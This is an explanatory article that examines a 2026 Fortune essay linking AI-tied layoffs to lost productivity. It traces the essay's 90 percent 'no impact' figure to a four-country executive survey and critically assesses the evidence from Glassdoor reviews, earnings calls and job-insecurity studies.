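# The August 2026 Fortune article on AI, productivity and layoffs, and the evidence behind it

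## What Fortune published in August 2026 and where its 90 percent figure comes from

Many companies began using generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that produces text, images or computer code on request, after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Many hoped it would raise labour productivity, the output per worker or per hour worked. Economists disagree about how much productivity has risen as a result. Meanwhile, some employers have cut jobs and given AI as the reason. An AI-tied layoff is a job cut that the employer publicly links to AI, whether or not AI caused it.

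On 22 August 2026, the American business magazine Fortune published an essay by Mark Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh. Ma (2026), *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, argues that layoffs tied to AI make workers fear for their jobs, that this fear turns them against the technology, and that their hostility offsets the gains companies expected from it. Most of the essay describes research Ma did with colleagues, but the 90 percent figure in the headline comes from a survey of executives by thirteen economists at central banks and universities, and Ma is not one of them.

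### How the essay travelled

The article first appeared on The Conversation, a website where academics explain their research to general readers and which lets other outlets reprint its articles. The Conway Daily Sun, a New Hampshire newspaper, posted a syndicated copy of Ma's *Layoffs tied to AI hurt worker productivity* on 12 August 2026, so the original was published on or before that day. The original headline ended with "the reason may surprise managers".

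Fortune reprinted the text ten days later, with Ma and The Conversation in the byline and a note about the Creative Commons licence at the foot. It is a researcher's account of his own findings, with advice to managers, and not Fortune's reporting. In the essay, the 90% figure takes up one sentence near the top, where Ma uses it to establish that the gains are missing before he offers an explanation. Fortune's new headline made the figure the main news and added that "some are still cutting jobs". Nothing in the essay shows that "some" refers to the same executives, though readers will naturally assume it does. US public companies announced the layoffs, while the survey covered executives at firms of many sizes in four countries, and Ma does not describe matching the two groups.

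Fortune had already covered the survey behind the figure on 17 February. In *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment*, Rogelberg (2026) compared its findings with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Futurism, a technology news site, covered the story after Fortune, on 25 August. In *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, Tangermann (2026) helpfully linked to the survey paper itself and noted that Ma "was not involved in the research". However, Tangermann credited the survey to researchers at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the American organisation that had circulated the paper, although most of the paper's authors work elsewhere. The next day, IT之家 published the story in Chinese as *九成美企高管称过去三年AI未影响就业，且“完全未影响”生产力* (2026). The headline attributes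 the answers to nine in ten executives of US companies, omitting the other three countries surveyed. This makes little difference to the number, since the American answers are close to the pooled ones.

Ma's research and the executive survey are separate pieces of work, though some summaries of the Fortune article describe a joint study by Ma and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, one of the regional banks of the US central bank. The confusion is understandable, because both involve executives and both found little sign of gains from AI. In one analysis, Ma and colleagues examined about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which a listed company's managers discuss results with investors. They compared the tone of managers' comments about AI with productivity figures drawn from company finances. The tone was consistently optimistic, but they found no significant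 relationship between the optimism and productivity. Ma's team did not question the managers themselves, whereas *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) reports a survey that asked executives directly what AI had done at their own firms.

| Claim in the essay | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| About 90% of executives see no productivity gain from AI yet | The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues |
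| Productivity growth since 2021 probably owes more to remote work or downsizing than to AI | Other evidence, which the essay does not name |
| AI investment announcements and AI-tied layoffs rise together | Ma's study of announcements by US public companies |
| Share prices barely react, on average, to the layoffs | Ma's study of the layoff announcements |
| Workers write about AI more negatively than about their jobs in general, and more so after AI-tied layoffs | Ma's study of reviews on Glassdoor, a site where workers rate employers |
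| Productivity is higher where workers feel better about AI | Ma's study, combining Glassdoor reviews with company finances |
| Managers' optimism about AI has no significant link to productivity | Ma's study of about 10,000 earnings-call transcripts |
| Half of Americans fear that AI could cost someone in their household a job | A Reuters/Ipsos poll |

### The paper behind the figure

In the essay, Ma identifies the source only as "one Atlanta Federal Reserve study". *Firm Data on AI* fits that description well. The Atlanta Fed issued it in its own series in March 2026, four of the thirteen authors work there, and the American data come from a survey the bank runs. Its result also matches the 90% figure. Another survey with Atlanta Fed economists among its authors, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, covers nearly 750 corporate executives and reports positive productivity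 gains, so it cannot be the source of the figure.

Calling the paper an Atlanta Fed study is defensible but rather narrow. Its other authors work at the Bank of England, the Deutsche Bundesbank (Germany's central bank), Stanford and several other universities. Three of its four surveys are not American. The authors also state that the views are their own, not the banks'.

It is a working paper, a study that researchers circulate for discussion before a journal has reviewed it, and one of its main figures changed between versions. The abstract of the February version, which Yotzov and colleagues also issued through Stanford's Hoover Institution, put the share of firms reporting no impact at "over 80%". The March revision puts it at nine in ten. The Atlanta Fed's page for the paper, dated 24 March, still carries the older abstract, so a reader checking Ma's 90% there will find "more than 80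 percent".

The results are the same in the body of both versions: more than 90% of firms report no effect on employment, and 89% report none on productivity. The authors do not explain the rewording, but the older abstract may count only firms that reported no effect on either measure, in which case both abstracts would be true. If 90% report no effect on jobs and 89% report none on productivity, the share reporting neither effect must be between 79% and 89%, which is consistent with "over 80%".

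### How the economists asked

Four teams added matching questions to business surveys they already ran. The Atlanta Fed used its Survey of Business Uncertainty, an online panel with about 1,000 responses a month, in November 2025. The Bank of England used its Decision Maker Panel, which draws about 2,500 responses a month from British businesses with ten or more employees, between November 2025 and January 2026. About 2,500 German firms answered through the Bundesbank's online panel in January 2026. In Australia, Macquarie University asked 602 firms between 1 and 8 December 2025. The total comes to nearly 6,000.

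The respondents can fairly be called executives, but "CEOs" is much less accurate. Chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers make up about 70% of respondents to the American survey and around nine in ten in the other three countries. In the British panel, nearly two thirds are finance directors and only about one in seven is a chief executive. The thousands of CEOs in Fortune's February headline were therefore largely finance directors, which may not be a drawback for questions about sales and headcount.

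Yotzov and colleagues emphasize how they recruit respondents. To keep out impostors, the teams in the United States and Britain first telephone people to confirm their position and company, then move them to the online panel, and they pay nobody. They cite earlier research in which as many as 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of such narrow groups were not who they claimed to be.

The productivity question was what difference adopting AI had made to the firm's "volume of sales per employee" during the previous three years. Economists usually define labour productivity by output, and sales per employee is a common stand-in for it in company data. The employment question took the same form but was about the number of employees. Executives chose among five answers: a large positive effect (above 5%), a small positive one (below 5%), none, a small negative one or a large negative one.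 To calculate averages, the authors counted each large effect as 7.5% and each small one as 2.5%, positive or negative.

The 90% figure is a weighted average, so "nine in ten executives" is shorthand. The American, British and German results are weighted by employment, so an answer from a firm with 1,000 staff counts for more than one from a firm with 20. The Australian results are unweighted. The authors then averaged the four countries in proportion to their number of responses. This gives Germany, with its 2,500 firms, more than twice the weight of the United States, so the American results are more relevant than the average to an article about American layoffs.

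### What the executives reported

Across the four countries, 69% of firms were using AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. A firm counted as a user if the executive ticked any item on a list of technologies, so a company where one department drafted newsletters with a chatbot counted the same as one that had rebuilt its operations around AI. Text generation with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, was the most common, at 41%. Data processing with machine learning and visual content creation were each at about 30%, and robotics was at 9%.

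The US Census Bureau found far less AI use in the same months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the bureau's survey, puts the share of American firms using AI in at least one business function at 18%, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is the better comparison with the 78%, and the gap is still large. The wording of the questions probably explains part of it. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* compares the Census Bureau's regular survey with a European one and suggests that a single general question misses use that a list of specific technologies reveals. Who answers may also matter. Yotzov and colleagues point out that Census respondents are typically not executives and may not know what the whole firm is doing. Neither explanation settles which figure is closer to the truth. If the Census figure is closer, a finding that AI has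 changed little at most firms is much less surprising.

The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About 28% did not use it at work, 41% used it for up to an hour a week, and 7% used it for more than five hours.

The main results, as Yotzov and colleagues report them, are these. The forecasts are cumulative changes over three years that executives attribute to AI.

| | No effect on employment so far | No effect on productivity so far | Average productivity effect so far | Forecast: productivity | Forecast: employment | Forecast: output |
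|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four countries | over 90% | 89% | +0.29% | +1.4% | −0.7% | +0.8% |
| United States | 89% | 91% | +0.24% | +2.25% | −1.2% | +1.1% |
| United Kingdom | 89% | 89% | +0.29% | +1.9% | −1.4% | +0.5% |
| Germany | 95% | 91% | +0.24% | +0.9% | −0.1% | +0.8% |
| Australia | 81% | 79% | +0.49% | +0.9% | +0.1% | +1.0% |

Ma's "about 90%" is accurate for both the pooled figure (89%) and the American one (91%), but these cover all firms, including those that use no AI. Non-users presumably answered that AI had had no effect on them. If they all did, the 11% of firms that reported some effect on productivity would all be among the 69% that use AI. About 16% of AI-using firms would then have reported an effect and roughly 84% none, which is only slightly below 90%.

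The average effect in the table's fourth column can be above zero even though the third column shows that nine in ten firms report no effect, because the remaining firms report more gains than losses. In an invented group of 100 firms of equal size, 90 report no effect, eight report a small gain, counted as 2.5% each, one reports a large gain, counted as 7.5%, and one reports a small loss of 2.5%. The sum is 20 + 7.5 − 2.5 = 25, so the average gain across the 100 firms is 0.25%, about what the American executives reported. "Ninety percent of firms saw no gain" and "AI raised productivity slightly" are both true of this group. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a plain-language summary of the paper, calls the effects so far "small", which is closer to the average than the Fortune headline is.

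The average depends a lot on a few firms and on the value the authors chose for large effects. If the one firm with a large gain in the example had gained 20%, it would still have ticked "above 5%" and the survey average would still be 0.25%, but the true average would be 0.375%. The survey is good for finding out how common effects are but much less precise about their size, especially if the gains from AI are concentrated in a handful of companies.

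### What executives and workers expect

The Fortune essay leaves out the other half of the survey, in which the same executives forecast AI's effects over the next three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and lower employment by 0.7%. Yotzov and colleagues added these two effects to get a 0.8% rise in output, with the small discrepancy due to rounding. They translate the employment forecast into about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028 across the four countries, not counting any jobs that new companies create.

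These averages, too, reflect changes expected by a minority of firms. Looking three years ahead, 60% of firms still expected no effect on productivity and 63% expected none on employment. A fall in employment also need not mean layoffs. The Bank of England's team asked some of the British firms that expected a reduction how it would happen, and they expected about two thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people.

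In December 2025 the researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 workers in the United States in a separate survey. On average, the workers expected AI to raise employment at their firms by about 0.5% and productivity by 0.9% over three years. The paper's abstract compares the 0.5% rise with the 0.7% fall in employment that executives across all four countries expected. But American executives expected a fall of 1.2%, so the gap between workers and executives within the United States is about 1.6 percentage points, wider than the abstract suggests. The workers' expectations are somewhat at odds with the Fortune essay's picture of a fearful workforce, although people can expect their employer to grow and still worry about their own jobs.

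### What "no impact" can and cannot establish

There are good reasons to take the answers seriously. The respondents know their firms' sales and headcount and gain nothing by posing as executives, and the American and British panels have closely tracked national output and employment figures over the past decade. Yotzov and colleagues also compared executives' forecasts for their firms with what happened a year later. Where one firm expected sales growth ten percentage points higher than another's, its actual growth was about five points higher on average. Yotzov and colleagues interpret this as evidence that executives can also forecast the effects of AI. The comparison supports trusting their forecasts of overall sales, but it did not test their forecasts of AI's effects.

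A finance director can look up how much the firm sold but can only guess how much it would have sold without AI, and has no later figure to check that guess against.

A small effect is nearly impossible to guess because sales per employee at an ordinary firm can move by several percent a year with prices, orders, staff turnover or one large customer. If AI added 1% over three years, an executive would have no obvious way to see it and could honestly answer "no impact". The survey is therefore much stronger evidence against large gains at most firms than against small ones.

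Sales per employee can also stay flat while the work gets easier. If ten people in an accounts department each save an hour a day with AI, and the firm keeps all ten and sells as much as before, its sales per employee do not change, however they use the spare hour. The measure can also mislead by rising when a firm has not cut its costs. A firm that cuts its staff from 100 to 98 and keeps the same sales shows a rise of about 2%, even if it now pays a software supplier as much as it saved in wages.

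The survey answers cover the three years up to the winter of 2025–26, months before Fortune reported them in August 2026. AI use was changing a lot in between, judging by the British panel, the only one with an earlier round of the same questions. In that panel, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the turn of the year, and executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week.

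The survey cannot explain the missing gains. Executives might report no impact because their firms barely use the tools or adopted them only recently, because the savings do not increase sales, or because workers resist. The AI questions that Yotzov and colleagues describe do not cover morale, so Ma's explanation depends on Ma's own data.

Two of the US figures are some evidence against the idea that AI layoffs are holding back productivity. 91% of firms reported that AI had no effect on productivity, and 89% reported none on employment. At least 80% must have reported neither effect, so at least 80 of every 91 firms without a productivity effect also had no change in headcount that their executives attributed to AI. Cuts at those firms are therefore unlikely to explain the missing gain. The argument has gaps. An executive who publicly blamed AI for a layoff with other causes could truthfully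 tell the survey that AI had no effect on employment, and workers may be frightened by cuts they read about elsewhere. Ma also studied listed companies, which tend to be much larger than the typical firm in these panels. Still, if job insecurity is holding back productivity across the economy, most of that insecurity would have to come from something other than AI-related cuts at workers' own firms.

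## Mark Ma's argument that layoffs tied to AI lower productivity

The executives in the survey reported that AI had changed little at their firms, but their answers could not show why. Ma's explanation is that layoffs tied to AI frighten the workers who keep their jobs and turn them against AI tools, which help only if workers use them well.

Ma developed this explanation with Yuye Ding, a doctoral student, and other researchers through a project called the AI Sentiment Tracker. Ma and Ding had earlier studied return-to-office mandates and argued that they did not improve company performance. According to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, a June 2026 reprint of Ma's interview with the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, the tracker covers more than 3,200 firms. Its six measures are the share of AI talent at a firm, hiring, retention, salary premiums,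 employee AI sentiment and management AI sentiment. The two sentiment measures track how positive or negative workers are when they write about AI at their employer, and how positive or negative executives are when they discuss AI on earnings calls.

### The argument in steps

Ma argues that managers of listed companies usually judge an investment by its short-term effect on profits and the share price. After spending heavily on AI, they need to show a return. If they expect the tools to make each employee more efficient, they also expect to need fewer employees for the same work, and cutting jobs lowers costs immediately. Some companies in the study cut jobs before investing in AI, to free up money for it.

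The company wants its remaining workers to use AI every day, but it has just given AI as the reason for dismissing their colleagues. Ma calls AI-tied layoffs "self-defeating" because workers who expect to be dismissed next have little reason to make the tools succeed, so the company loses the efficiency it hoped for.

Ma leaves implicit a step that strengthens the argument. The people doing a job often know best where AI could save time in it, and they can keep that to themselves. Suppose an employee finds that a chatbot can do a quarter of her work. Telling her manager might earn her a $1,000 bonus. It might also show the manager that the team needs one fewer person, and losing her job would cost her $30,000 in pay while she looked for another. If telling raises her risk of dismissal by more than about three percentage points, she is better off keeping quiet. A round of AI-tied layoffs could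 easily raise her estimate of that risk by that much, and her manager would never find out what the company had lost.

This argument does not depend on AI having caused the layoffs. If a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway, workers who believe the explanation will be just as frightened.

The argument applies only if AI is a tool that workers operate. Where software can do a job from start to finish, the feelings of the person who used to do it affect output much less. Ma expects AI to move in that direction. In the interview reprinted by the Miami Herald, he predicted that AI would become cheaper and that massive layoffs would come within five to ten years. If he is right, workers' cooperation matters most now, while companies still depend on it.

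### What Ma's team has reported

Ma describes the data as millions of Glassdoor reviews, thousands of company financial reports, and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. Workers' comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. They complained of poor training, few chances to improve their skills and weak leadership on AI, and some doubted that the tools made them more productive. Their comments about job security were the most negative by far. Employees' sentiment about AI fell sharply when companies announced layoffs tied to AI, and it was strongly associated with productivity.

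Ma gives no figures for these effects in either the essay or the interview. He says the team used employers' financial information to calculate productivity, but he doesn't explain how, or say which other differences between firms it took into account. These omissions matter most for the link between sentiment and productivity, because many things could produce that link.

Another problem is that Ma doesn't say how large the effect is. In the interview, he said that employee sentiment "significantly explains" productivity. A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but in a large sample the effect can be tiny. If each of 3,200 firms counted once, a correlation of 0.035 would pass the usual test for significance, and sentiment would account for about 0.1% of the variation in productivity between firms. In the essay, Ma calls employee sentiment "one of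 the strongest predictors" of productivity when firms use AI, which suggests a much larger effect, but readers can't check this.

Ma may also be reading too much into the link between investing in AI and cutting jobs. Ma reports that announcements of AI investment and of AI-tied layoffs rise together, considers this unlikely to be a coincidence, and interprets it as a corporate strategy. But interest in AI grew throughout the period, so both kinds of announcement would probably have become more common even if the companies investing in AI were not the ones cutting jobs. It would be better evidence if companies that invested in AI went on to announce more of these layoffs than similar companies that didn't. The companies that cut jobs first to pay for AI are a more convincing sign of a strategy, though Ma does not say how many there were.

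### Whether the layoffs turn workers against AI

This is the best-supported part of the argument. HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* (2026) summarises a report by Chris Martin, an economist at Glassdoor. Among reviews that mentioned AI, the share that were positive about it fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026. According to Allwork.Space, which covered the same report, reviews critical of AI were six times as likely to mention layoffs. Glassdoor attributes some of this to AI-related change being concentrated in certain kinds of work.

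However, staff become gloomier after any layoff. In Glassdoor's *Layoffs cast a long shadow*, a study of layoffs in general, words expressing anxiety appeared 67% more often in reviews during the first year after a layoff than before it, and 90% more often in the second year. Employees' sentiment about AI might therefore fall after an AI-tied layoff simply because there was a layoff. Comparing AI-tied layoffs with layoffs of similar size that employers explained in some other way would settle this, but Ma does not mention having made that comparison.

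Ma's team could reply that it measured comments about AI, not general morale. In the interview that the Miami Herald reprinted, Ma said that workers "are still satisfied with the firm" but unhappy about its adoption of AI. That reply is reasonable, but a worker who is furious about a layoff may be harsher about everything, including AI.

Daniel Keum and Simeng Wang of Columbia Business School have a method that would help test whether AI-tied layoffs make workers angrier about AI in particular. In *Positional Technology* (2026), they analysed 12 million Glassdoor reviews and compared the tone of the sentences about AI with the tone of the whole review. If the layoffs have this effect, the gap between the two should widen after a layoff announcement.

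Another difficulty for Ma's argument is that workers can fear or dislike AI without any layoffs. In *Mixed Signals*, a summary of research on responses to generative AI, Cai reports that affected employees became more concerned about job insecurity and gave their chief executives worse ratings, while employers reduced hiring. Going by figures in Allwork.Space, three quarters of the Glassdoor reviews critical of AI did not mention layoffs. Other complaints were that employers forced workers to use AI (14%), that it distracted the company from its main business or hurt customers (13%), and that it was used for surveillance or internal communications (10%).

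### Whether hostility to AI lowers productivity

Ma's whole argument depends on the link between employee sentiment and productivity, which is the hardest part to establish. In the interview reprinted by the Miami Herald, Ma interprets the association between them to mean that "the negative sentiment by employees is hurting productivity". But the same association would appear if poor results made workers unhappy, or if something else caused both.

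A hypothetical company with 1,000 employees and annual sales of $200 million loses a large customer, and its sales fall by 15%. It then cuts 100 jobs and tells investors that AI will do the work. Its employees write angry reviews, some of them about AI. A researcher would find an AI-tied layoff, poor employee AI sentiment and low productivity in the same year. But the lost customer caused all three, and productivity would have fallen whatever employees thought of AI.

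Now suppose the same company cuts 100 jobs without losing a customer. In the first few months it fills existing orders and its sales stay the same, so sales per employee rise at once. Even if fear among the remaining staff then reduces sales by 5%, sales per employee are still higher than before the layoff.

| | Employees | Sales | Sales per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | $200 million | $200,000 |
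| Sales fall 15%, then 100 jobs go | 900 | $170 million | about $188,900 |
| 100 jobs go, sales hold | 900 | $200 million | about $222,200 |
| 100 jobs go, then fear costs 5% of sales | 900 | $190 million | about $211,100 |

Falling sales would make the association Ma found look stronger than the true effect of sentiment, while staff cuts with steady sales would make it look weaker, because productivity would seem to rise just as workers became most hostile. If Ma's team measured productivity by sales per employee, it could fairly say that it found the association despite this second bias. Readers can't tell which bias is larger without seeing the regressions.

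The team has employee reviews and company accounts with dates, so it could partly separate cause from effect. It could compare each firm with itself over time, adjust for earlier sales growth, and check whether sentiment worsens before productivity does. Even then, bad reviews could come first without causing lower productivity, because employees often know that a company is in trouble before this shows in its accounts.

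Workers' comments about AI may also mostly reflect what they think of their managers. HR Dive, a trade publication, covered a study that compared how much companies talked about AI with how much they had put into practice. Someone quoted in the article said employees "are judging the people leading the transition" and that trust in management suffered most. Well-run companies probably have both more trusting employees and higher productivity. If so, AI sentiment would predict productivity even if workers' feelings about AI did not affect their output.

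Ma's team could point out that researchers have often found it useful to study employee reviews alongside company results. Gimpl (2025), in *The Wisdom of Electronic Employee Crowds*, surveys this research, including finance studies of how employee satisfaction correlates with stock returns and firm value. But this research also makes the objection more pressing, because if general satisfaction goes with better results, the team needs to show that AI sentiment still predicts productivity among firms whose employees are equally satisfied overall. A simple test would be to include each firm's overall Glassdoor rating in the same regression.

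The kind of work a company does could mislead in a similar way. In *Why office workers are turning against AI*, Merchant (2026) reports that directors and more senior staff were the most positive about AI in Glassdoor's breakdown by occupation. Product managers, recruiters and software engineers also leaned positive, while insurance claims adjusters were among the most hostile. A company full of software engineers may well have higher sales per employee than one full of claims adjusters for reasons unrelated to how employees feel about AI. Comparing firms only with others in the same industry would remove much of this problem, and Ma's team may have done so, since it is standard practice.

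Ma also does not report how much the workers used AI. He writes that many employees are "resisting AI", but a review can show that someone dislikes AI without showing whether they use it. Fear might make people use AI more. In the interview that the Miami Herald reprinted, Ma described workers as "kind of competing with each other about who will survive", and he advised students to practise with AI to become more competitive. Employees who take that advice would use AI even if they disliked it. Records of AI use at firms before and after layoffs would be much better evidence of how layoffs affect AI use than any number of reviews.

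### Who writes about AI on Glassdoor

Few of the millions of reviews mention AI. In the data that Keum and Wang used, only 0.91% of reviews in 2026 did, so a company with 500 reviews that year would have four or five about AI. Mentions had grown about ninefold since 2021, when there would have been roughly one per 1,000 reviews. Ma's team may have searched for a wider range of terms, but its measure of employee AI sentiment at a typical firm probably still depends on a few people, especially in the earlier years.

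Random error in a measure of sentiment usually makes its association with productivity look weaker, so a strong association found in noisy data, if anything, strengthens Ma's argument. Such error is a bigger problem for a before-and-after comparison at a single company, where one angry reviewer can change the result.

A more serious worry is that the people who write about AI differ from those who don't. Keum and Wang found that senior employees mentioned AI more often than junior ones, even within the same firm, year and occupation. The difference was more than twice as large for favourable mentions as for unfavourable ones. Senior staff tended to connect AI with strategy and innovation, while junior staff's complaints were more likely to be about their careers. Keum and Wang's explanation is that senior people decide how the company uses AI and can benefit whether it helps or replaces their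 subordinates.

A firm's average AI sentiment therefore depends partly on how many of its reviewers are senior. If a company dismisses junior staff and keeps its managers, later reviews may come from people who like AI better, and the average could rise even if every individual becomes more hostile to AI. The average could also fall without anyone changing their mind, if the layoff prompts junior employees to write reviews. Glassdoor reviews include job titles, so Ma's team could address this by comparing reviewers at the same level of seniority.

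Dismissed employees also write reviews, and they have obvious reasons to dislike whatever their employer blamed for the layoffs. They could account for part of the sharp fall in sentiment that Ma reports, which would make it weak evidence about the workers whose productivity is in question. But Crist (2025), in *Layoffs lead to decline in Glassdoor ratings*, reports that after layoffs in general, ratings fell by 0.13 stars out of five overall and by 0.16 among current employees. This supports Ma, since it shows that the people who kept their jobs also gave lower ratings, though it covers overall ratings rather than views of AI. Ma's team could repeat the analysis using only current employees' comments about AI.

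Keum and Wang tested whether the mix of Glassdoor reviewers had changed as AI spread. They found no change in seniority or types of occupation between 2020 and 2026, and seniority on Glassdoor continued to track seniority in LinkedIn career histories. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out selection entirely. Their checks are reassuring about long-term trends across many firms, but they could easily miss a sudden burst of reviews after one company's layoff.

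Keum and Wang's results support Ma in one important respect. Current employees who mentioned AI rated their employers lower on leadership, career opportunities, pay, work-life balance and culture than colleagues who did not, though this gap shrank or reversed among senior staff. Keum and Wang present these findings as correlations. They did not study productivity, so their work cannot confirm the effect on productivity that is central to Ma's argument.

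Studies of Glassdoor reviews have found mixed results on whether AI makes workers unhappy. Keum and Wang cite one by Yildirim, Yilmaz and Miric that links AI adoption to lower satisfaction and another by Chiong and Xie that finds positive effects among employees with moderate exposure to AI. According to 4 Corner Resources, a staffing firm, Glassdoor itself found no statistically significant fall in overall satisfaction among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. That finding fits Ma's remark that people can dislike AI and still be content with their employer, but it makes a large loss of effort somewhat less likely.

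### What the managers' optimism can show

Ma contrasts the workers with their managers, whose tone on earnings calls had no significant relationship to productivity. He concludes from this that employee sentiment matters more than managers' optimism. The result for managers is weak evidence for that, because he also found them consistently optimistic. If their tone varies little, even an important effect on productivity would be hard to detect.

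The precision of such a comparison depends on how many observations there are and how much the tone varies. If managers' tone varied only a fifth as much as employees' did, Ma's team would need 25 times as many observations to measure the effect of a given change in tone equally well. At four calls a year, the team's roughly 10,000 transcripts would cover only 500 companies for five years.

Ma also does not report testing whether the two results differ from each other. That test is needed because two effects of similar size can differ in statistical significance if one is measured less precisely.

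Managers also have good reason to sound confident in front of investors, whatever they privately think. Their tone may reflect how executives talk on earnings calls more than how well they lead AI adoption. How much they talk about AI might be more informative. *Curse or Blessing*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, measured AI adoption at 509 large American firms between 2009 and 2020 by how intensively managers discussed AI on these calls.

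Keum and Wang did find a relationship when they studied executives through anonymous Glassdoor reviews. Where senior executives had mentioned AI more in their reviews over the previous three years, employees below them rated the company's leadership and culture lower. This does not show that executives' enthusiasm harms productivity either, but it is a reason to think their attitudes may matter. Keum and Wang also cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 76% of executives believed that employees were enthusiastic about AI, while only 31% of employees were. The gap that Ma describes between managers and workers therefore appears outside his data too, though its effect on productivity is a separate question.

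### Research on job insecurity

Psychologists were studying job insecurity, a worker's fear of losing their job, long before generative AI. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Insecurity and Employee Performance*, published in 2019, pools the results of many separate studies and gives the following correlations. The corrected figures allow for imperfect measurement.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with job insecurity | Corrected |
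|---|---|---|
| Performance of core tasks | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| Contributions beyond the core job, such as helping colleagues | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Behaviour that harms the employer | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| Creativity | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Working safely | −0.16 | −0.18 |

Insecure workers thus tend to perform somewhat worse, and Ma's argument depends on this. The result for creativity is so uncertain that there may be no relationship. The correlations are small, with insecurity accounting for about 3% of the variation in task performance even after the correction. They also varied so much between studies that the relationship may be absent or reversed in some workplaces.

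Still, a small correlation could matter because executives expect only small gains from AI. Suppose the standard deviation of output among a company's workers, a measure of how much they differ, is 20% of the average. With a correlation of −0.17, a one-standard-deviation rise in job insecurity would go with 3.4% less output. That is more than the 2.25% that American executives in the survey expected AI to add to productivity over three years. One standard deviation is a big rise, enough to make an average worker feel more insecure than about five sixths of their colleagues. A rise a third as large would go with a loss of about 1.1%, or half the expected gain.

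These sums assume that insecurity causes the poor performance. Some of the causation surely runs the other way, because people who do their jobs badly have more reason to worry about losing them, so the loss caused by fear may be smaller. Ma's team could argue that its data on layoff announcements improve on most of this research, since an announcement gives a date on which workers suddenly had more to fear. But the team would have to track output as well as sentiment after the announcement to use that advantage.

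The older research also concerns job insecurity in general, while Ma's claim is specifically about AI. Frightened employees might do all their work slightly worse but use AI as well as before. The company would still lose productivity, but it would need a different remedy, since better AI training would do little for people who were mainly worried about the next round of layoffs.

### Whether layoffs themselves lower productivity

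Ma reports that AI-tied layoffs lower sentiment and that low sentiment goes with low productivity, then infers that the layoffs lower productivity. Ma's essay does not compare productivity at firms with and without such layoffs, although its original headline, "Layoffs tied to AI hurt worker productivity", would lead most readers to expect that comparison.

That inference can fail even if both findings are correct. Sentiment and productivity might be associated because of lasting differences between good and bad employers, in which case a drop in sentiment after a layoff would not change productivity. The drop might also last only a few weeks. And a layoff can affect productivity in other ways, such as by removing people whose work was no longer needed or someone who knew how an old system worked.

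A call-centre experiment provides some of the missing direct evidence. For *Measuring the Indirect Effects of Adverse Employer Behaviour on Worker Productivity*, Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues (2020) hired people for two shifts and laid off some of them before the second. The remaining workers were 12% less productive than workers in two comparison groups. Because the researchers controlled the layoffs, falling sales or bad management cannot explain the difference.

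The experiment does not test job insecurity, however. In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity*, the researchers explain that they set up a temporary workplace to keep career worries out of the results. Their evidence suggests that people worked less because they thought the employer had behaved unfairly. This supports Ma's conclusion more than his explanation. Layoffs can reduce the productivity of those who stay, but resentment alone may cause this, without fear or any change in how people use AI. It is hard to say whether a 12% drop in a two-shift job would last for months in a permanent one.

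A survey by Gartner, a research and consulting firm, is more directly about companies using AI. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, reports that 80% of the companies surveyed had reduced their workforce and that the reductions did not correlate with higher returns. According to Recruiting News Network's repost of the story, companies reporting high returns had reduced their workforce at nearly the same rate as those reporting small returns or worse outcomes.

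This undermines the idea that companies get returns from AI by cutting jobs. It also doesn't support the claim that job cuts prevent those returns, because then the companies with high returns should have cut jobs less often. Ma's team might reply that counting whether a company made cuts ignores how large they were and whether it publicly blamed AI. The team might add that returns include the wages saved, so equal returns could hide some damage to output. Both points are fair and justify a better study, but neither is evidence that the cuts damaged output.

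Whether a layoff is "self-defeating" also depends on the wages it saves. If the invented company with sales of $200 million cuts 100 jobs that each cost $80,000 a year, it saves $8 million. If fear among the remaining workers then reduces sales by 5%, the company loses $10 million in revenue, but some of its costs fall too. At 40 cents of lost profit for each dollar of lost sales, the drop in sales reduces profit by $4 million, so the company is still $4 million better off. Sales would have to fall by 10% to cancel out the savings. A layoff can undo the productivity gain that managers hoped for from AI and still make financial sense to them, which may be why they are harder to persuade than Ma suggests.

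### Ma's advice to managers

Ma advises companies to share the gains from AI with their employees by investing in skills and expanding opportunities, instead of simply laying people off. He expects companies that do so to profit most from AI. The essay does not compare companies that followed this advice with those that did not, so his prediction remains untested.

The advice is sensible even if Ma is wrong about the role of fear. Workers in his data complained about a lack of training as well as about job security, and training would address the first complaint directly. The call-centre experiment by Heinz and colleagues suggests that perceived unfairness lowers productivity. *Job Insecurity and Job Performance* also identifies organisational justice, the sense that an employer treats people fairly, as a buffer against insecurity's effect on performance.

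Making the promise believable is difficult. In the earlier example, the employee who had found a time-saving use for AI kept quiet because she did not know what her manager would do with the information. A written guarantee that nobody will lose a job because of AI for two years might persuade her to share it, but it would also prevent the company from making the cuts that managers often count on to pay for the technology. A training course would not persuade her, and neither would a larger bonus unless she trusted the company to keep her on.

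## The argument that AI's gains are real but slow to show in revenue

Ma assumes that the gains are missing. Another view is that many firms already gain from AI, but the benefit takes time to reach their sales. If so, productivity figures would look weak for a while even at a company where nobody feared for their job, so damaged morale would not be needed to explain them.

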